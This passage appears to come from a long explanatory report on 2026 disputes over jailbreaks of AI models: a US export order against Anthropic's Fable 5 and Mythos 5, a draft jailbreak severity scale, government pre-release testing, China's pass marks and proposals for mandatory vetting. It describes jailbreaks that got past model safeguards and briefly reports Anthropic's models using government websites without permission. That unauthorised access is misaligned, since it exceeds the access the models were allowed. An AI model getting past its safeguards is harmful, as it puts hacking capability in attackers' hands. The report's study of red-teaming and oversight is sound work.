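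The test record was even less useful for Mythos 5, which the order also covered, because that model runs without Fable 5's hacking classifiers. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the Fable 5 jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, red-teaming Fable 5 could not have addressed it.

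Part of the test record arguably helped the government's case. On launch day, UK AISI publicly described its partial jailbreak, and SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) suggested that this prompted the order, though later accounts point to Amazon instead. Still, an official who read UK AISI's result would have had good reason to take Amazon's report seriously.

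Officials also insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. No test record could meet that standard, and Anthropic had said before the order that it probably couldn't either. The government later accepted a much lower standard.

The government had published no test record that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard. Those documents would show whether officials had evidence that Amazon's technique unlocked more than Anthropic admitted.

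The test record didn't prevent the order, which came about four hours after the call Anthropic describes, but it helped the company publish a detailed defence within hours.

### What ended the dispute?

The two models returned by different routes. For Mythos 5, Lutnick approved a list of users. In his letter of 26 June, he mentioned "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Such a list wouldn't work for a public product like Fable 5, so any technical fix had to be in its safeguards.

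Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It reported that the classifier stops that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9 per cent. Neither figure covers an attacker who changes the technique. If attempts are independent, someone repeating the same technique would have an even chance of getting at least one reply past a 99 per cent filter after 69 attempts, and past a 99.9 per cent filter after 693.

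Anthropic reports that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's claim that the order was based on the government's own evaluation. CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the order, or the department may have decided that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the dates or methods of CAISI's tests.

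The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with official testers, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Some of this extended existing work, since the US government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

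It isn't clear which of these steps persuaded officials. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but didn't explain what had changed. The talks may also have gone better because Amodei took a hands-off role while Tom Brown, another co-founder, met Lutnick, according to people quoted in Fortune's report of 27 June 2026.

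The new classifier's timing and narrow target suggest fixing the reported flaw mattered more than the weeks of testing before launch. But the government also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to safety. Security experts were protesting, a customer had sued, and allies had lost access without warning. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had been cut off overnight.

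The settlement meant that some users' harmless requests would be blocked. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging, which Opus 4.8 would then handle, but it didn't estimate how much more. When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can interrupt far more harmless sessions than attacks. Suppose one coding session in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of attacks but wrongly interrupts 1 per cent of harmless sessions. It would interrupt about 100 harmless sessions for every attack it stopped. Some of those sessions would belong to the security teams whose work Stamos and his co-signatories had wanted to protect.

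## How serious is a single successful jailbreak?

Testers in the public bounty found two jailbreaks before Fable 5's launch, and Amazon's researchers found one afterwards. Those counts are a poor measure of the danger, because a jailbreak can unlock anything from a harmless script to a whole class of attacks. If ten readers each trick a publisher's chatbot into revealing an ending that any review would give away, and an eleventh finds a trick that opens every unpublished manuscript, the publisher should worry most about the eleventh. Counts also depend on how hard people look, since a developer who stops looking will find none.

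In June, Anthropic and US officials argued about how serious Amazon's finding was without an agreed way to measure it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), and said that industry partners and the government had given feedback. Quartz (2026) identifies the partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview.

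### How the scale works

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

To find the level, a rater scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
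|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | On how many different targets and tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the trick into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
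| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the trick? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on the quality of the output. If only one answer in ten works and only an expert can tell which, the score falls because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models rather than skill at hacking, so a jailbreak can be easy for a beginner to use and still give a professional hacker no new capability.

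The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Adding makes sense on an exponential scale. If one more point on any axis multiplied the expected harm by the same factor k, a jailbreak with scores a, b, c and d would cause harm in proportion to

kᵃ × kᵇ × kᶜ × kᵈ = kᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁺ᵈ

and the total would track the harm. Anthropic gives no evidence, though, that a point for breadth is worth as much as a point for discoverability.

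If the capability gain is zero, scoring ends and the finding is rated CJS-0. For other findings, raters may use their judgement to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another open one.

### Anthropic's Log4Shell example

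Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. It let attackers run their own code on other people's machines until the owners installed a fix, which was released in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different times to find this flaw.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it at that time gives an attacker a large capability gain and rates as severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output provides no capability gain, and the scoring stops at CJS-0.

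The 2021 case also shows why raters need the power to raise a level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, it scores zero for discoverability too. The total could then be modest even though the flaw threatened a huge number of systems. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this situation because it includes new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely used software.

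*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a simple database attack like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

### Scoring a harmless finding

Suppose a student asks Fable 5 how to check whether a website's security certificate has expired, and the classifier blocks the question. The student rewords the question, gets an answer, and posts that wording on a forum.

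The capability gain is zero because any browser shows the expiry date. Breadth is low because the wording helps with only one task. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability both get the maximum score, because the wording works on the first try and anyone can read the forum. If the rater simply added the scores, those two could place this finding above a confidential jailbreak that would help real attackers. The zero rule prevents that, and the student's finding is rated CJS-0.

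But the result applies only to what the student obtained. If the same wording also got Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model could, the capability gain would be high, and the forum post would make the jailbreak much more serious. A careful rater would try the wording on harder tasks before scoring the capability gain as zero.

### How does this compare with scoring software flaws?

Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell received the maximum of 10.0, according to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021), and the security company Rapid7 still listed it at 10 in an analysis updated in June 2026. The draft's rating for a jailbreak that finds the same flaw, however, has dropped to CJS-0.

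Both ratings are reasonable because they measure different things. A CVSS score measures how much harm a flaw allows on an unpatched machine, and that harm doesn't shrink when more people learn to find the flaw. A CJS level measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do.

Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* gives Log4Shell's estimate as 97.6 per cent in February 2024, more than two years after the fix. That was higher than the estimate for 99.998 per cent of listed flaws. A jailbreak that concerns a flaw criminals still use can therefore rate CJS-0, which means that blocking the model's answer would take very little away from them.

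Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns developers not to repeat security teams' mistakes with CVSS. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score. Research cited in the article found that this worked no better than picking flaws at random, because a severity score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision method that considers more than severity.

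The CJS scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers where the model runs. A jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions. Each company could adjust the rating for its own systems, but Resilient Cyber doubts that many would, since most never did so with CVSS.

### What if other models catch up?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. By September, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download that is also strong at building exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests.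 The same attacks failed against protected Claude models.

A Fable 5 jailbreak that unlocked only what GLM-5.3 also offers could have been rated severe on the scale in June and CJS-0 in October, even if nobody had fixed it. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking abilities available to malicious users, so ratings for individual jailbreaks can fall while the overall danger rises.

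The Log4Shell example makes the moving baseline look more harmless than it is. The baseline moved in that case because defenders learned to find and fix the flaw, whereas with GLM-5.3 it moved because attackers got a new tool. The capability gain from a jailbreak falls in both cases, but the public became safer only in the first.

There is still a good argument for a moving baseline. Engineers have limited time, so they should first fix the jailbreaks that give attackers something new. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a hacking ability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice, so a fixed baseline could leave developers blocking routine work for years.

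The same problem arises with whole models, since each release can look harmless compared with the last. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the resulting gradual rise in danger "risk creep" and treats the choice between fixed and moving baselines as an open question.

Developers could publish two ratings for a jailbreak, one against current tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date. The first would help engineers decide what to repair first, and the second would show whether models were becoming more dangerous when jailbroken. Each rating needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison so that others can check it later.

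### Would the scale have settled the dispute over Fable 5?

Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. A rater who accepted that evidence could have scored the capability gain as zero and stopped there. But officials were worried about what else the technique might unlock, and the other three scores wouldn't have measured that either. It is also unclear from the draft whether a rater can raise the rating of a finding that stopped at zero.

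Discoverability poses another problem for a government that cares most about the worst case. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, which makes sense if the attackers are ordinary criminals. A foreign intelligence service, though, can pay for that work, and such services were among the concerns behind the Commerce Department's order. Raters could raise the level for this reason, but the result would then depend on their judgement about the attacker, which was part of the original disagreement.

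A shared scale would still have narrowed the argument. Anthropic could have published its scores for Amazon's finding, and officials would have had to say which score was wrong. If they disputed the score for capability gain, both sides would have known to test the technique on tasks that only Mythos-class models can do.

The CJS scale covers only hacking. A jailbreak that got past Fable 5's separate classifier for biology and chemistry would have no CJS level, however dangerous it was. Developers could write similar scales for other subjects, but a biology scale would need a different way to judge breadth, because breadth in the draft is based on counts of software vulnerabilities and types of attack.

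### Who should do the rating?

The companies drafting the scale have an interest in low ratings, which weaken the case for withdrawing a product. Resilient Cyber says this raises the same doubts about credibility as software vendors scoring their own flaws, which some do. The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but a company could still score capability gain too low at the start, where a single zero ends the process.

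Outside testers already complain about how developers respond to jailbreak reports. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before launch. Developers listen to its reports but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

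Competition between developers can't replace an independent rater, because all of them would benefit from a scale that rated everyone's jailbreaks leniently. Developers can reply that they know their own models best and that rivals in the drafting group will object if one of them rates itself too leniently. Amazon did report Fable 5's flaw, despite its large investment in Anthropic.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, published by the think tank CNAS on 26 June 2026 while Fable 5 was still offline, proposes that the government assess how serious each reported jailbreak is. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce the jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then rate it on how many subjects it covers, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people can obtain the method, and its "depth", meaning whether it works for a single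 answer, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out itself.

Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, but depth describes UK AISI's progress against Fable 5 well, because UK AISI went from getting single answers to getting several malicious steps in a row. CNAS would also base the government's response on the rating, ranging from a simple fix to cutting off public access.

### Competing scales and later proposals

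Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to move to a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. That system had reached version 0.8 by the time of the article and covers AI flaws in general, including corrupted training data. Its founding members come from government agencies and from companies including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member, and so has a stake in the recommendation.

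0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula that gives quite different results. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* awards up to four of ten points for the number of developers and models affected, up to three for the range of subjects and up to three for the danger of the output. A jailbreak with full marks for subjects and danger would score about 6.5 if it worked on one of 31 models, from one of five developers, and 10 if it worked on all 31.

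On the CJS scale, a jailbreak that works on every developer's models might rate as less serious than one that works on only one developer's. This could happen if raters count jailbroken rival models among the tools an attacker already has, because each developer's weak safeguards would then make the others' failures look less serious. Counting only what rival models provide without a jailbreak would avoid this problem. The final version of the scale should specify which rule applies.

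FAR.AI measures how much it costs an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably, not how severe a single jailbreak is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four models under identical conditions in July. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost and severity are best considered together, because a jailbreak matters little if it unlocks nothing new, and matters less if almost nobody can afford to find it.

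The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a common rating system in the style of CVSS, as Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble criteria in Anthropic's draft. The idea now has support beyond one company, but the forum is still an industry body.

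A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Within six months, the agencies would publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The levels would apply to models, so officials would still need a way to judge whether a particular jailbreak meant a model's safeguards no longer met the requirements for its level.

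## How do governments test models before release?

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test frontier models before release, but only with the developers' consent, and neither institute can stop a launch. China instead requires companies to reach numeric pass marks before they offer a chatbot to the public. The American system changed quickly during 2026, and the government keeps much of it secret.

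### What does CAISI do?

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

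The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure abilities that matter to national security. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. CAISI also tests safeguards by attacking them, as it did with the old and new safeguards on Fable 5.

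By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not list the models, the length of each test or the results, so the total may count a two-day check the same as a month's work. CAISI has published detailed evaluations of some Chinese models that anyone can download and test, such as its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The public learns about its tests of American models mostly from the developers, as when Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards.

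CAISI's budget is $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too little for reliable, systematic testing. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on their joint evaluation programme. Anthropic has promised computing power for government research, which helps but makes a government tester more dependent on a company it tests.

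CAISI has no power to block a release. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. According to Sexton, the officials who heard about Amazon's jailbreak had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The officials who could withdraw the model were therefore largely not the ones who had tested it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

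Britain set up UK AISI after hosting the first global AI safety summit in 2023. The institute tests what the most advanced models can do and how people could misuse them. It says its funding is £66 million a year, several times CAISI's budget.

UK AISI also publishes more about named American models. It described its partial jailbreak of Fable 5 on launch day, and later published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour during a test. But it can't stop a launch or demand access to a model, and the release of Mythos 5.1 showed the latter.

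UK AISI's influence comes from its expertise and from what it publishes. Because it tests models by invitation, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing developers. But it promptly described the Fable 5 jailbreak, which suggests that this doesn't always stop it from reporting problems.

### What did Trump order in June?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5's launch. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the administration had considered a 90-day government review, which the final order cut to 30 days.

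The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

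Within the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

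Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to hospitals' security teams on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also fit the order's description. The full period would be much longer than UK AISI had with Fable 5, and would include about 20 business days, which is the length considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice.

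The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The order also sets no standard for safeguards. A test without safeguards would give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same result, although the June dispute was about Fable 5's classifiers. Agencies could use their early access to investigate safeguards, but the order doesn't require them to.

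The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model. Officials therefore can't use that section to require licences, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on the disclaimer alone in court.

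### How voluntary was GPT-5.6's limited launch?

OpenAI had been voluntarily showing GPT-5.6 to the US government for about a month before the model's planned launch in June. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy then asked the company to limit the launch to partners approved by the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

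On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 organisations, which it did not name. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and did not want government control of access to become the norm.

The public launch followed on 9 July, after more testing and talks. When news reports said the government had cleared the release, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

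As far as the public record shows, the official was right about the law. OpenAI received a request, not an order, and had its own reasons to cooperate. A limited preview gave defenders an early start, and in September the company also chose to release GPT-6 Astra in stages.

But OpenAI got the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor's best models offline. A company in that position could reasonably expect to be penalized for refusing, even if nobody made a threat. The Mondaq analysis argues similarly that participation in the framework as a whole may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

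The approval of individual customers also went further than an outside safety test. A test gives a developer evidence to weigh against other evidence, but this approval gave the government a say in who could buy the product. The June order does provide for officials and developers to choose early partners together, but in late June the framework meant to set the rules for this did not exist yet.

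The direct effect on OpenAI was fairly small, since the public release came 13 days after the limited one. Because OpenAI agreed to the request, its experience can't settle whether the system is voluntary. A better test would be a developer that refuses such a request, launches anyway and suffers no retaliation.

### The secret framework

The Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly proposed edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but wouldn't reveal its contents. The next day, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

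The White House does not plan to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies outside the process can't tell whether a model they are building would be covered, and allied governments don't know whether they could count as trusted partners.

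Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that officials now choose which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress. The GPT-5.6 launch supports the claim about customers. The White House would dispute the rest, since it says companies make their own release decisions.

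The first documents arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of records, and the government agreed to respond.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. It had to provide an index describing them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through it:

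- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record about its legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The earliest message in the index dates from the day before GPT-5.6's limited release, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The index also shows that the framework is only seven pages long, which would leave little room for detailed test methods, though the classified benchmark may have separate documents.

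The government's reasons for withholding the records included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal advice. For the framework itself, it relied partly on the exemption for classified information. But in August a White House official had told Axios that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggested the framework was not classified at the time. The June order required secrecy only for the benchmarking process. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

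There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train models on published questions, which would inflate the scores, or hold a model's score just below a published threshold. Publishing the list of partners could also help attackers choose targets. These reasons apply much less to rules about how long a review lasts, who sees the results, or what a developer can do if it disagrees, because publishing those rules wouldn't reveal how to carry out an attack.

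### Who gets to test first?

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). One reason given for putting US agencies first was that "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

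The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, each additional copy raises the risk of theft or a leak, and the government may want time to fix its own systems first. But if US agencies use most of the time before launch, UK AISI may get even less than it had with Fable 5.

The administration soon reversed the policy, allowing American developers to share unreleased models with Britain again, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal doesn't require companies to share their models. The episode shows how easily a request from another country's government can interrupt UK AISI's work.

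### From the framework to the accord

By autumn the administration was asking for more than early access. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI) (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

After Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government websites without permission, a new White House task force announced on 9 October that AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic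 disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). OpenAI had good reason to treat even a voluntary request as compulsory in June, but the government did not explain how it would enforce the mandatory duty it announced in October.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Audits could make companies' claims about their tests easier to trust, but the agreement remains nonbinding, and an auditor hired by the company has the same conflict of interest as any other paid evaluator.

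### China's pass marks

Since August 2023, China has required companies whose public AI services could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The current national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but a company that ignores it will struggle to register.

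The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Companies build banks of test questions from this list, then draw a random sample and count the results.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
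| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer questions it shouldn't refuse? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to do it, and regulators can also test the service. The third test prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must include subjects such as China's political system and history, where refusing would be the easiest way to avoid trouble. Anthropic's robustness tests for Fable 5 had no equivalent of this test.

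The samples are large enough to separate good services from slightly worse ones. A model that gives acceptable answers 92 per cent of the time has about a 99 per cent chance of passing the first test with 1,000 questions, compared with about 3 per cent for a model that does so 88 per cent of the time. A company also knows the required standard in advance, unlike an American developer outside the secret framework.

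The Chinese tests have a clear pass mark, but they mainly cover what a chatbot says and don't measure whether an AI agent can break into a network. A service can also pass while answering 5 per cent of the questions it should refuse, which would be a serious failure rate for questions about dangerous information. Someone who asked it 14 such questions, chosen at random, would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A skilled attacker who adapted each attempt could do much better.

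Western governments could adopt China's published thresholds and its limit on needless refusals without its political criteria. To set a threshold for hacking, they would first need an agreed measure of how well safeguards hold up against experts who spend several days trying to bypass them, which is much harder to produce than a list of questions.

### The case for mandatory vetting

Sexton argues that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same for the most powerful AI models, keeping any that fail off the market. Under the present system, a developer can stop cooperating and the White House can intervene whenever they like.

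Sexton's main example of the second problem is the Fable 5 order, since officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. He asks whether they would have responded the same way to a reported jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. His claim that the two models have similar capabilities is weak, because he supports it by comparing their coding skills, while officials were worried about hacking. But his complaint about unequal treatment doesn't depend on that claim, because without a published standard, nobody can check whether the government had a good reason to treat two models differently.

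He wants reviews to continue after release, to give defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and to draw on classified information where necessary. Any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. CAISI could do the vetting itself if Congress gave it at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its current budget.

Alternatively, the government could license private auditors called independent verification organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included these in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. AI companies would pay the auditors to check their safety claims and procedures. If an auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend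 or restrict the model, even if it was still in development.

Including development is important because some of the worst incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, happened before launch. But Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. An auditor has to report an imminent catastrophe, but the company can still launch if the evidence is incomplete, as it was for Fable 5. The bill would therefore provide warnings but not the mandatory vetting he wants.

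### Would mandatory vetting work?

Vetting could be slow. AI companies release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. Delay also creates a safety risk, because defenders have to wait for better tools while criminals can use whatever is already available. A law could limit the harm by giving the agency a fixed period, such as the 30 days in the June order, and by letting defenders use the model during the review. Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens if the agency misses the deadline. An underfunded agency would let models launch before it finished testing them if approval were automatic, and would hold up releases if it weren't.

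Critics also fear that a president could use the power to punish disfavoured companies. Supporters can reply that the government has already shown it can take a model off the market without a vetting law, and that a statute with published criteria would at least let a court check a decision against them. This reply is weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because it gives the emergency power to the commerce secretary, who also signed the Fable 5 order. The auditors would add an independent technical opinion, but officials could bypass the auditors by using export controls unless Congress also limited those.

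Private auditors might reduce political interference, but if developers choose and pay them, an auditor that finds too many faults may lose business to a more lenient one. Licensing helps only if the government is willing to revoke the licence of an auditor that misses obvious problems. Congress could go further and have CAISI assign auditors to companies, with the fees going through a common fund. A government agency doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it still relies on developers for access and recruits from the same small group of experts.

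The hardest objection to answer about a vetting agency is that its tests would be weak. It would have to decide whether to allow or block each release on uncertain evidence. Suppose it reviews 200 models, of which 10 are too dangerous to release, and its tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others. It would block 8 dangerous models and let 2 through. It would also block 19 models that were safe to release, about 70 per cent of all the models it blocked.

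Those results may be acceptable if each wrongly blocked model loses only a month while the agency repeats its tests, and if the 8 dangerous models it stops would have caused catastrophes. But 19 wrongly blocked models looks like far too many if they stay off the market for years, or if the 8 would have caused only minor harm. The harm from long delays is a strong argument for the time limits that Sexton proposes. The 2 dangerous models that pass are a separate problem, because users may trust them more once the government has approved them.

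A law could also set standards for testing without requiring a particular score. For example, it could give expert testers the exact version planned for release, at least 20 business days to attack it, and the right to publish their main findings. A developer that launched before the testers finished would have to explain why. Following these rules would not prove a model safe, but the rules would remain useful after new models had learned to answer any fixed set of test questions.

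## What can regulators and courts do with the test records?

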